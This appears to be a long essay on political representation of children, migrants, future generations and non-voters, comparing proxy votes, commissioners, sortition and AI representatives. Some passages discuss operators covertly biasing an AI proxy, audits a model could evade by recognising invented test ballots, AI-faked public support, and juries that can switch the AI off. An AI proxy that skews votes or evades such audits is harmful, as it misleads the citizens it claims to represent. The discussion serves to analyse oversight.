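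Under-age people and migrants without the vote both had some preferences that neither the electorate as a whole nor politicians shared. Voters aged 18 to 25 did share those of under-age people, so a legislature that wanted proxies for teenagers might do better to choose young adults than parents. There was no such match for migrants. Citizens and politicians also largely thought that children, young people and future generations deserved the same representation as adult citizens, but they did not think this of migrants. Belschner and colleagues conclude that proxy representation is a weak alternative to the vote, especially for migrants.

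### When the proxy is a machine

A language model has no use for 700 yen, so it wouldn't face the temptation that 16 of the 30 selfish students gave in to, but the people who build and run it might. Suppose a city is voting on whether to spend a school grant on teachers or tablets, and the company that operates the children's AI proxy also sells tablets. The company could try several versions of the model and keep one that happened to favor tablets, without ever instructing it to vote for them.

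Officials could test for this more easily than they could test a parent. Secret ballots protect human voters from pressure and bribery, but a machine doesn't need that protection, so officials could publish how it voted and why. They could also give it hundreds of invented ballots, changing only whether the operator would profit from the tablets or the teachers, and see whether its votes shifted toward the profitable option. The test wouldn't work if the company could recognise the invented ballots or change the model afterwards.

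One operator could also do far more damage than one parent. Parents who misuse their children's votes do so for different reasons and often for opposing parties, but a single company holding the votes of every American child would control nearly a quarter of all possible votes. If it cast all of them and only about half of adults voted, it would cast more than a third of the total. A legislature could reduce this risk by dividing the votes among several operators, but only if their models didn't all make the same mistakes.

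Even a faithful machine could lose the support of people who vote for themselves. Suppose 36 of 100 adults support a measure that would help children, and a machine adds 30 proxy votes for it, so it passes with 66 of 130 votes. If two of the 36 adults switch sides in response, it fails. None of these experiments used a machine as the proxy, but the 2019 results suggest that officials should at least explain whose votes the machine is casting. Voters who accept that children should have a say may still object to a company voting on children's behalf.

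The machine's instructions would also have to be more exact than those in the experiments, because "vote for this child", "vote for children" and "vote for future generations" can require different votes, as the mothers' paradox shows. A model could also learn the public's uneven solidarity through preference learning. If its raters think that children deserve equal representation and migrants don't, it could learn to argue harder for children. Officials could check its votes for teenagers against the opinions of voters aged 18 to 25, but no group of voters allows a similar check for migrants, so a builder would have to ask migrants themselves.

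## Speaking for people not yet born

A builder can ask migrants what they want, and children will eventually be able to complain about how their proxies voted. People who will be born in the 2090s can do neither while today's decisions can still be changed. Suppose a parliament is considering a bill to pump an aquifer dry, which would make water cheap for 60 years and scarce afterwards. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls democracy's bias towards such bills presentism. The bias comes partly from features of democracy that people value, such as politicians answering to living voters and holding office for only a few years. One possible remedy is to appoint someone to speak for the people who would inherit the dry aquifer, but there is a serious argument that nobody can represent them.

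### Why it may be impossible

The argument has four premises:

1. Representatives need authorisation from the people they represent, or must at least answer to them. Unborn people can't appoint anyone, and by the time they could dismiss a representative, that person will have left office or died.
2. A representative without instructions needs some evidence of what the constituents want. Unborn people don't want anything yet.
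3. Today's decisions shape what they will want. People who grow up in a country that has paved over its wilderness may not miss it.
4. Today's decisions also affect who will exist.

The last premise runs into what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. The aquifer bill would affect where people live, what jobs they take and whom they meet, and so when they have children and with whom. After a century or so, there might be nobody alive who would also have been born if parliament had rejected the bill. The people facing the water shortage would then owe their existence to the bill. As long as their lives are worth living, it hasn't made any of them worse off, so they seem to have no complaint for a representative to pass on.

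Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, points out that a representative with the deciding vote on a bill that affects who will be born would be choosing her own constituents. Whichever way she voted, she could say she had acted for people who would otherwise never have lived.

*Representing the Future* (Campos, 2020) concludes that nobody can politically represent future persons, mainly because of what representation is. On this view, representation gives silent people a political voice of their own, and claims against whoever speaks for them, rather than just repeating interests that already exist. Voters get this standing by giving or withdrawing their consent. Because unborn people can't do either, anyone who claims to represent them invents the constituency as well as the message, and could attribute almost anything to it. Someone who resembles future people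 or shares their interests may be a useful advocate, but is not their representative.

Campos argues that future people's interests can still count, because parliaments should already be representing children. Children exist, laws apply to them, and they have an interest now in how the rest of their lives will go. A girl born in 2026 may live until 2110, and in 2090 she will need much of what people born in 2070 will need. If parliament protected her water supply for life, it would also protect theirs for decades. But this argument works only where the interests overlap. If the aquifer would last until 2130, nearly all of today's children would be dead before it ran dry, and representing them would give parliament little reason to reject the bill.

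### Replies to the argument

The premise about accountability is weaker than it looks. Zwarthoed applies Jane Mansbridge's distinction between controlling representatives through sanctions and selecting people who already want to do the job well. People rely mainly on selection when they appoint judges or hire nannies, and a parliament could choose advocates for future people this way. But an employer can fire a bad nanny, and a higher court can overturn a bad judgment. Selection is safest when somebody can still correct a poor choice, and unborn people need someone alive today to do that for them.

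The lack of preferences matters less for basic needs. Thompson quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that the tastes of our remote descendants are unlikely to include "a desire for skin cancer". They will presumably want clean water too, but it is harder to know how much of it they would give up for better hospitals. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, add that future people will disagree with each other about such priorities, as people do today.

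Beyleveld and colleagues answer the non-identity problem by appealing to human rights. Anyone who pursues any goal needs things such as health, food, shelter and accurate information. If human beings have rights to these things, whoever is alive in 2090 will have those rights too. A parliament can violate them even if it makes no one worse off than they would otherwise have been and doesn't know who the people will be. The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly argued that we know somebody will have these future interests, even though we can't say who.

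This reply deals with the worst cases. If the dry aquifer left people without safe drinking water, the bill would violate their rights. If they had safe water at five times the price, the bill might violate nobody's rights and harm no particular person, yet most people would think it worse than leaving the aquifer full. To explain why, an advocate would have to appeal to the value of people living well, whoever they turn out to be. As Thompson notes, ordinary representation fits badly with an abstract value like this, because it assumes identifiable constituents.

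Campos is therefore probably right that nobody can fully represent unborn people, since they can't consent to a representative or dismiss one. Someone can still argue for what those people will need. An advocate who only addresses parliament needs good arguments, but one who votes there also needs to explain why living voters should accept the result.

Zwarthoed describes a further difficulty, the "Münchhausen problem", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If living people don't care about the future, they will choose bad representatives for it, and if they do care, the future hardly needs representatives. But this assumes that representation can't change how much people care, and researchers can test that assumption.

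### Reserved seats and delays

Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that parliaments reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, who would propose and vote on laws like any other member. Environmentalists would supply the candidates and elect them. Dobson didn't say how many seats to reserve, so Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, assumes 5 or 10 percent. These members would know a lot about aquifers, and their voters would punish them for supporting a bill that would drain one. But with five seats out of 100, they could block such a bill only if the other members were almost evenly split or would trade votes with them.

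The main weakness is the choice of electorate. Environmentalists would have two votes each unless they gave up their ordinary one, which Dobson thought they might agree to do. Ekeli objects that other people care about the future too, and that the future also depends on matters such as public debt and pensions. Environmentalists disagree about what is best for future generations, for instance on nuclear power. The water industry could found a "sustainability" association and enrol its employees, so somebody would have to decide which groups qualify.

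In 2005, Ekeli proposed giving every citizen a second vote, to elect 5 percent of legislators from parties devoted to future generations. Ordinary parties, business lobbies and trade unions could not set up such parties, and courts would enforce the ban. Zwarthoed objects that this would give courts a great deal of power, and that citizens might vote for whichever future party asked the least of them.

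Ekeli's later proposal gives ordinary legislators a new power instead. If at least a third of them believed that a bill could seriously harm future people, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum one to two years later. They would first have to make a plausible case that the bill would do harm. Its supporters would then bear the burden of proof and could take the dispute to a constitutional court. In a parliament of 100, 34 members could hold up the aquifer bill even if the other 66 voted for it.

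Any opposition with a third of the seats would have the same power, whatever its motives. A party that disliked a new tax could argue that the tax would slow growth and harm future generations. Ekeli relies on the court to reject such abuse, so judges would have to assess decades-long economic forecasts. The rule also applies only to new laws. If farms were already draining the aquifer, the rule would not speed up a bill to stop them, and the farms' allies might use the rule to delay it. Living voters, who may want cheap water, would also decide any referendum.

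### Trustees of democracy

Thompson proposes that living citizens act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving later citizens at least as much control over their collective decisions as people have now. The trustees wouldn't need to know who those citizens will be or what they will want, such as whether they will prefer cheap water to wilderness. They would eventually need counterparts in other countries, because a country's citizens in the distant future may descend largely from people who now live elsewhere.

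The trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen more or less at random. They could suspend a law that seriously damaged future democracy until a court reviewed it, or require the government to publish a "posterity impact statement", but they couldn't overrule parliament. Thompson thinks they are more likely to have too little power than too much. Politicians could also capture a commission by appointing people who share their short-term outlook. Random selection makes this harder, though an assembly's members would still depend on whoever briefed them.

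How much this would protect future people depends on the bill. If the aquifer bill included a 99-year contract that no later parliament could cancel, the trustees would have a strong case against it, because it would take a decision away from later citizens. If the bill only allowed the aquifer to be drained, later citizens could still vote but couldn't restore the water. The trustees could then object only if they thought the shortage would undermine democracy itself, or if they thought democratic control includes having water left to make decisions about.

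### More votes for the young

Another approach gives more power to living people who will be around for longer. In *Age-Weighted Voting*, MacAskill (2019) sketches a system in which the votes of people aged 18 to 27 would count six times. The weight would fall by one every ten years and reach one at age 68. He thought the idea needed much more investigation, but reports an estimate that it would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40. If people live to about 85, the median voter could then expect to live another 45 years instead of 30, which is still not long enough to see the aquifer run dry in 60 years.

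In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell (2024) defends giving younger people's votes more weight, even apart from the results. The argument builds on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of weighting votes by each voter's stake in the decision. A parliament makes laws on nearly everything, so Angell assumes that a year under those laws affects everyone about equally. But some voters will die before the next election. Today's laws also limit what later parliaments can do, as the Brexit referendum did, so a 20-year-old will live with the consequences for decades longer than an 80-year-old. The years a person has left are therefore a rough measure of their stake.

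To answer the worry that this system would further disadvantage people who die young because of injustice, Angell says everyone could have the same total voting power over a lifetime. If the total is 100 points, someone who lives through four elections might get 40, 30, 20 and 10, while someone who lives through five gets about 33, 27, 20, 13 and 7. But officials could only do this exactly if they knew in advance how long each person would live.

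Age-weighting helps the unborn only indirectly. It gives young people extra power because of their own stakes, and they may use it for themselves. One reader of MacAskill's proposal warned that politicians would court young voters with promises such as forgiving student debt. Another cited psychological studies in which older people were generally more patient, and sometimes more altruistic. MacAskill answered that the studies on patience dealt with delays of months, and that a 21-year-old has much more reason than a 60-year-old to care about money that arrives in 40 years.

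In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested surveying the public each year on whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes. People could bet now on the results of future surveys, and the odds would forecast how later citizens will judge today's laws. Bettors would lose money if they misjudged the people answering in 2056, some of whom haven't been born yet. But the odds would have no legal force, and another participant worried that people would answer dishonestly to influence the markets of their own time.

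### Commissioners for future generations

Several countries have created offices to speak for future people. Zwarthoed reports that Hungary's ombudsman must have a law degree and an excellent academic record on the environment, and can't hold another job or political office. Israel's commissioner had to be an expert in relevant fields. These rules favor knowledgeable and independent candidates, but living politicians still control the offices.

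People not yet born cannot protest when a state demotes or closes an office that speaks for them, as happened in Hungary and Israel. Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. The ombudsman could investigate complaints from the public and press the authorities to suspend decisions that threatened the environment. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged the office into that of a general human rights commissioner and made the ombudsman a deputy. Israel's commission, created in 2001, could ask for time to examine bills, but parliament let it lapse after one five-year term.

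Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can advise them, review their work and publish recommendations, but can't block their decisions. In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new stretch of motorway across protected wetlands near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited both its cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made.

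### Arguing as a future person

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has tested whether speaking for future people can change what living people choose. In *Future Design* (Saijo, 2019), he describes proposing a "Ministry of the Future", in which living people would negotiate on behalf of later generations. He then learned that the Iroquois had long made decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

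Saijo and colleagues tried this in 2014 with 180 Japanese students. In their game, which Katsuki and Hizen later used to test proxy ballots, each group of three could take a larger sum at later groups' expense. Saijo's team asked one member of some groups to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member's earnings still depended on the present group's decision. Of the groups with such a member, 60 percent (21 of 35) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) of those without one.

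The role also seems to have influenced the other two members. By the end of the discussion, 54 percent of them favoured the sustainable sum, compared with 28 percent of people in ordinary groups. This is evidence against the Münchhausen problem, because people who would otherwise have taken the money apparently came to care more about later groups, or at least to act as if they did. When all three members were already generous, the role made no clear difference. In Katsuki and Hizen's experiment, proxy ballots raised the sustainable share by less than ten percentage points. An advocate who takes part in the discussion may therefore do more good than an extra vote, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different procedures.

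The effect may be smaller elsewhere. The 60 decisions came from only 12 chains of groups, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The researchers also warn that students may have felt pressure to do what their professors asked. More importantly, everyone knew that later groups would want more money, so the experiment tested whether an advocate can overcome selfishness, not whether one can know what people in 2090 will need.

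The method may also work for people who decide alone. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) found that having each participant take the next generation's perspective before choosing led to more sustainable choices.

In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked residents to imagine travelling to 2060 in a time machine and draw up policies from there. According to *Future Design*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, those who played future people said they felt no conflict between that role and their present selves. They may have come to care about the people of 2060, or they may have assumed those people would share their opinions.

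### Letters from 2050

Researchers have also had language models speak as future people. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one with limited action. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that a model wrote in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child. The model personalised the child's letters with the child's name, age, gender and location.

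Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. The letters may have raised the share of parents who donated by three or four percentage points, but the margin of error was about six. The analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, 659 of whom read the report and 480 their child's letters. If the parents who kept reading the letters were more receptive, the analysis would have exaggerated the letters' effect, which makes the lack of a detectable effect on policy support and donations more convincing.

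Nothing in the letters came from a future person. The forecasts came from En-ROADS, a climate simulator, and the researchers chose which scenarios to show and presented one as good and the other as bad. The language model supplied the voice, which it had learned from existing text. The policy package included large subsidies for nuclear power, which a real child might grow up to oppose. These children were already alive, so a researcher could ask them in 2050 what they think, but nobody alive today is likely to be able to check a letter from 2150.

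*The Empty Chair* (Fulay, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that transcribes a discussion as it happens and adds simulated comments from absent people with a stake in it. The paper reports a trial in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. An assembly could use such a tool to simulate a resident of 2090 as easily as an absent campus cleaner, but it could ask only the cleaner whether the simulation was accurate.

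MIT GOV/LAB (2025) ran a workshop that gave AI a more modest role. According to mySociety's *How can AI and civic tech build consensus for climate policy*, the plan was for a chatbot to ask participants to consider future generations before they suggested climate policies and voted on each other's ideas. Participants would have to work out for themselves what future people need, as in Saijo's experiments, and others could question their reasoning.

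An AI representative for the people of 2090 would depend heavily on its maker's forecasts. Suppose the aquifer bill would leave those people with an extra 80 million euros, but they would then need a desalination plant, which costs 300 million today. If the maker assumes the price will fall by 3 percent a year, the plant will cost about 48 million in 60 years, and the system should support the bill. If the maker assumes 1 percent, the plant will cost about 164 million, and the system should oppose it. The maker must also decide whether a dried-up spring is a loss even when people have enough water. The system could write an equally moving letter from a grandchild under either set of assumptions. Before relying on the system, a parliament should find out what the maker trained it on and which forecasts and values it uses. It should also check whether the advice changes when other people supply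 the forecasts and values.

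## Correction, refusal and bringing the people themselves in

Unlike the people of 2090, abstainers can say whether an AI has represented them properly. But citizens usually hold representatives to account through elections, which abstainers skip. An AI that represents them needs checks that work even if most abstainers take no action.

Suppose a city council sets up an AI to represent the city's 100,000 abstainers, and the AI reports that 60 percent of them want night buses.

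### Interviewing a random sample

The council could put the same question to 400 abstainers chosen at random. If only 50 percent of abstainers wanted the buses, ten points below the AI's estimate, a standard significance test would detect the error about 98 percent of the time. But if the AI were wrong by the same amount about people under 25, and the sample included 40 of them, the test would detect that error only about a quarter of the time.

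An audit like this misses people who refuse the interview and covers only the questions the auditor thought to ask. The AI could be right about what abstainers think of the buses but keep raising buses at meetings when most abstainers care more about rent. Interviewers should therefore ask people what the council ought to discuss before showing them any of the AI's positions.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that whoever commissions a simulation should not control how it is tested. They also argue that official records are a poor test for marginalised groups, because past discrimination shaped the records. If the council had already cut evening services in poor districts, ticket sales would suggest that few people there travel at night. Luo and colleagues want the people affected to help choose the questions and assumptions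 before anyone builds the model, since a community that sees only the finished product can do little more than comment on it.

### Letting people correct their own representative

People who have their own AI agent can check it themselves. On the HABERMOLT website, users can edit or withdraw any opinion their agent has submitted, or have the agent rewrite it, and the site then recalculates the group's result. A weekly email shows each user the one recent action that a second model has picked as most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised an opinion.

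Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. The model that picks the action compares it with the agent's notes about the user, so it can't detect a mistake in the notes. When a user corrects a mistake, only the agent's later opinions change. If the agent has joined 40 discussions with a wrong idea of what the user thinks, the user has to find and fix 40 opinions. These users had signed up for an agent, and abstainers who never asked for one would probably check it even less. An AI that represents abstainers as a group has no individual opinions for them to correct.

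Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the models, code and data behind their digital twins. This would stop an operator from changing someone's twin without their knowledge, but it would give more work to people who may not open an email about it.

Reading what an agent said also doesn't show how much influence it had. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran almost 6,000 discussions in which AI agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model. A user could therefore find everything her agent said accurate and not realise that it had lost out to an agent that wrote longer messages. The researchers suggest limiting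 the number of turns each agent gets, but have not tested this.

### A jury that can switch it off

The council could also draw 50 abstainers by lot each year, pay them to examine the audit and the AI's statements, and let them suspend the AI. These jurors could catch problems that a survey would miss, such as the AI presenting a correct figure with contempt, or offering to give up the night buses in exchange for something abstainers don't want.

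Organisers of citizens' panels usually send out many invitations and choose from the volunteers, using quotas for traits such as age and sex. If 3 percent of abstainers volunteered, the council would need to invite about 1,700 of them to fill 50 places. Quotas couldn't correct for whatever made those few willing to take part. The jurors would also learn a lot about the council, which would make them less typical of the people they were drawn from.

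The jury's power depends on who can overrule it and who decides when it meets. In Ovadya and colleagues' scheme, an organisation at level 2 must normally carry out the public's decision but can veto it under rules set in advance. At level 3 the decision is binding, and at level 4 a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met. A council at level 2 could therefore veto a jury's vote to suspend the AI. At level 3 it could avoid a binding decision by never calling the jury. The safest arrangement is level 4, with a jury that meets whenever, for instance, an audit finds an error of more than ten points or 500 abstainers complain.

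### Published reasons and a limited role

Publishing the evidence for each position would let outsiders check it. Beth Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that when governments use AI to digest public comments, the results should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements and link back to the original evidence, and the people represented should be able to challenge them. A reporter could then trace the 60 percent figure to its source and might find that it came from 30 interviews, all in one neighbourhood.

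Publication is less useful for checking the model's own reasoning, because a language model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Publication also works best when somebody stands to lose from a mistake. Taxi firms would have reason to examine the case for night buses, but if an error suited everyone on the council, perhaps nobody would check. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who commissioned a simulation, who chose its scenarios and who tested it. Otherwise the developer, the commissioning office and the politician can blame one another.

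The council can also limit the AI's role so that errors nobody catches do less damage. If the AI only advises, the council can ignore bad advice. If it can put proposals on the agenda, a mistake wastes the council's time, but elected members still decide. If it votes, a mistake can decide the result. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes the strongest role, giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on all legislation, though few people would have time to check every vote.

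Gudiño-Rosero concludes that digital twins should mainly support decisions rather than make them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used data from a Korean public deliberation, also argues against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation enters the official record, people may treat it as an established baseline for later decisions. Even if the council uses the 60 percent figure only as advice, it could appear in a budget five years later without its margin of error, so the council should give each estimate an expiry date.

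### The right not to be represented

The Aboriginal activist Callum Clayton-Dixon refused to vote in Australia, where voting is compulsory. "We never consented to this political order being imposed on us," he said in a statement quoted in *Proportional Non-Voter Sortition*. An AI could accurately describe his grievances to parliament, but it would still make him take part in an institution he rejects.

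Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues (2019) take up Kennan Ferguson's argument that silence can be a form of political action, and not only a result of domination. In *Representing Silence in Politics*, Brito Vieira (2020) assesses attempts to represent silent people partly by whether those attempts dominate the people or replace their own involvement. An AI that spoke for Clayton-Dixon without giving him a way to stop it would seem to dominate him, even if it was accurate.

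Marcus Carlsen Häggrot and Chiara Destri, who wrote the article on non-voter sortition, argue that a legislature should reflect the full range of citizens' views, including those of abstainers. In their view this is a principle for designing institutions, which individuals can no more waive by abstaining than they can waive the separation of powers. They also cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of American non-voters had contacted their representative or senator, which is good evidence that many non-voters still want to be heard. The argument about institutions shows that parliament should hear views like Clayton-Dixon's, but not that anyone may express them in his name.

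A right to opt out would require protesters to learn about the AI and register with the institution they are boycotting. Asking people to opt in avoids this, but those who sign up are probably the least like other abstainers. An AI that votes in people's names needs permission from each of them, but one that only describes abstainers as a group could include them by default as long as it reports refusals separately. If 8,000 of the city's 100,000 abstainers refuse, the second kind of AI should claim to speak for at most 92,000 and not assume that those 92,000 would have answered like everyone else.

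Refusal should cover people's data as well as their names. Otherwise, an operator could take a protester off the list and keep using a model of that person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls models built from data that people did not meaningfully agree to provide "shadow twins".

### What a language model cannot supply

Lazar and Manuali ask what democratic decisions would lose even if models could predict people's votes reliably. They argue that taking part is valuable for its own sake, and point out that people can change their minds when they deal directly with someone who disagrees. A model trained on one survey treats their preferences as fixed. Repeated surveys could solve that problem, but people still wouldn't meet their opponents. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that AI agents would match the collective intelligence of real politics, in which opponents dig up information and leaders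 come up with ideas that nobody had put in a survey.

They want a fair and transparent procedure partly so that the losers would accept the result. If night buses won by 51 votes to 49, and a model had cast ten of the winning votes for absent people, opponents would have good reason to dispute those ten. Counting the votes in the ordinary way would not settle the dispute, because nobody could show that those ten people would have voted that way.

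The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers a partial answer. 746 Americans helped to divide three AI safety budgets, each by a different method. They discussed one budget themselves with AI agents. For another, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion in their place. For the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves.

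People who sent an agent also changed their minds. Their own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 when they joined the discussion themselves. Some of this shift may be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group filled in the same budget twice without a discussion in between. The other participants in the "direct" discussions were also AI agents, so the experiment didn't test what people gain from meeting human opponents. The budgets also had no real consequences for participants, such as the loss of a bus route. Lazar and Manuali made the same complaint about earlier experiments, in which people calmly discussed problems that mostly didn't affect them.

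In the case of abstainers, a better reply is that many of them are not having these discussions anyway. An AI that only advises takes no decision away from them and leaves the final vote to people whom opponents can challenge. The argument against letting the AI vote is much stronger. But even the case for letting it advise depends on the AI not making abstainers less likely to take part later.

### Displacement and manufactured support

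*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but that they lack the capacity to deal with. For example, a non-voter with two jobs is unlikely to read a 900-page transport plan, but an AI could find the part about closing her bus stop.

As with the villagers below the dam, the danger is that officials will then stop trying to reach her. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real participation can be slower, more expensive or more resistant. To test this, the council could introduce the AI in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare meetings, complaints and turnout with the other half. If participation fell, the council could withdraw the AI or require its operator to pay for more meetings.

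Whoever controls the AI could also use it to fake public support. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and organises signature collection. Invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers then fill online forums with support for it, and the measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. An official AI representative would make this easier. If it already spoke for 100,000 people, its controller could fake their support without inventing thousands of citizens.

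The controller could skew the results without falsifying any answers. Suppose different versions of the model give estimates that typically miss the true figure by about five points, some too high and some too low. If the controller tries 20 versions and publishes the most favourable estimate, the published figure will be about nine points too high on average. Low and colleagues warn that AI agents could distort decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might not notice. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

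Altman's proposed safeguards include watermarks on AI-generated content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits. In the night bus case, the council could settle on the model and the questions before anyone saw the results, and have an outside body interview the random sample. The interviews might also expose fake support on the forums, but that wouldn't require an AI representative.

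Representing people accurately does not protect them if whoever controls the AI is hostile to them. Luo and colleagues note that a government could use a simulation of immigrants' behaviour to design better services or to find the most effective way to drive immigrants out.

### Drawing legislators from the non-voters

*Proportional Non-Voter Sortition* proposes giving non-voters seats in the legislature instead of having an AI represent them. The legislators drawn by lot would have the same pay, powers and term as elected ones. Their share of the seats would be the abstention rate multiplied by a constant, k, which the legislature would have to set.

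In a chamber with 200 seats and 40 percent abstention, k = 1 would give non-voters 80 seats and leave 120 for elected members. With k = 0.5, non-voters would get 40. A country that elects one member from each district could instead keep all 200 elected members and add about 133 seats for k = 1, or 50 for k = 0.5.

The number of seats non-voters get also depends on how officials measure abstention. If a million people are entitled to vote, 800,000 are registered and 600,000 vote, abstention is 40 percent of those entitled but 25 percent of those registered. With k = 1, non-voters would get 80 seats on the first measure and 50 on the second.

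Carlsen Häggrot and Destri expect parties to try to win over non-voters because parties would lose seats when people abstain. At present, parties have more reason to mobilise supporters who might be busy on election day than to approach people who reject every party or find politics remote, since those people might vote for a rival. Suppose a party wins 30 percent of the 600,000 votes, and another 100,000 people then decide to vote. The table shows how many of the 200 seats the party would get.

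| The 100,000 new voters | Ordinary election | Sortition with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home after all | 60 | 36 |
| Split like existing voters | 60 | 42 |
| All support the party | 80 | 56 |
| All support its rivals | 51 | 36 |

Under sortition, the party gains from a general rise in turnout and loses no seats when its rivals' supporters vote. This supports the argument, but the party would still have some reason to keep those supporters at home, because in the last case its rivals would rise from 84 seats to 104, a majority if they work together.

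They also argue that legislators drawn by lot would bring non-voters' opinions and experiences into the chamber, including experiences of poverty and discrimination. If 80 seats were filled this way, a view held by 5 percent of non-voters would have about a 98 percent chance of having at least one supporter in the chamber. With 40 seats, the chance would be 87 percent.

Carlsen Häggrot and Destri accept that their case depends on non-voters having political opinions that differ from those of voters, which critics may dispute. They cite a study of many countries that found the typical voter was usually to the right of the typical citizen. They add that people with no view on a pollster's question may care about something else, and that people often form clear opinions when they have time to discuss an issue. Sortition would not reveal how anyone voted, and officials already record who has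 voted so that no one votes twice.

Refusals are a more serious problem, because officials would replace anyone who declined. Suppose half of non-voters were just busy on election day and the other half find politics remote. If 50 percent of the busy ones accepted a seat but only 10 percent of the others did, the busy ones would fill about 67 of the 80 seats. The salary might attract poorer people who avoid unpaid politics, but nobody has tested this. People who abstained in protest could also decline, but their abstention would still help create a seat for someone else. Leaving those seats empty would respect their protest better.

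A chamber with 80 allotted members could also be hard to govern, because parties would need 101 of the 120 elected members to form a majority without them. Carlsen Häggrot and Destri reply that citizens can reduce the number of allotted members to zero by voting. This gives the public some control over the group but not over any particular member, and abstainers would have to vote to use it.

### Sortition or an AI representative

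Non-voters would not get to select either an AI or the legislators drawn by lot. But those legislators could give their own opinions without other non-voters' permission, whereas an AI has to claim to know what other people think. The AI is easier to remove if a jury or court has the power to switch it off.

It is less clear whether 80 random people or an AI would be more accurate. Even with no refusals, a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points in measuring non-voters' support for a policy. An AI could draw on thousands of interviews, though errors in the model or in the choice of interviewees could bias its answers in the same direction on many questions. Legislators can also study a new bill and decide what they think, while an AI has to guess what non-voters would conclude.

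The AI would be much cheaper than adding seats. If each legislator cost 100,000 euros a year, 133 extra members would cost 13.3 million a year. An audit with 400 interviews at 200 euros each would cost 80,000, and paying 50 jurors 150 euros a day for ten days would cost 75,000, plus the model's running costs. But if the chamber kept its size, the allotted members would receive salaries that would otherwise go to elected members. A council that chose the AI to save money might also be tempted to skip the interviews and the jury.

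A party or company that wanted to control legislators chosen by lot would have to win over dozens of people who owed it nothing. The legislators might be inexperienced and rely heavily on officials or lobbyists, but influencing one would not give it control of the rest. Someone who controlled an AI representative could change its position on everything at once. Sortition can't replace an AI for every group, though, because it draws only from people who already have the right to vote, which excludes children, non-citizens and people not yet born.

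A city could also combine the two. In Brussels, 45 residents chosen by lot have worked with 12 or 15 legislators on parliamentary committees with well-defined tasks, according to newDemocracy's *Research and Development Note* (2022). A city could fill the residents' seats on such a committee with abstainers and give them an AI to search the transport plan and summarise interviews with other abstainers. These members could question the AI's account of the night buses, ask for more interviews if the account seemed wrong, and switch the AI off if they no longer trusted it.
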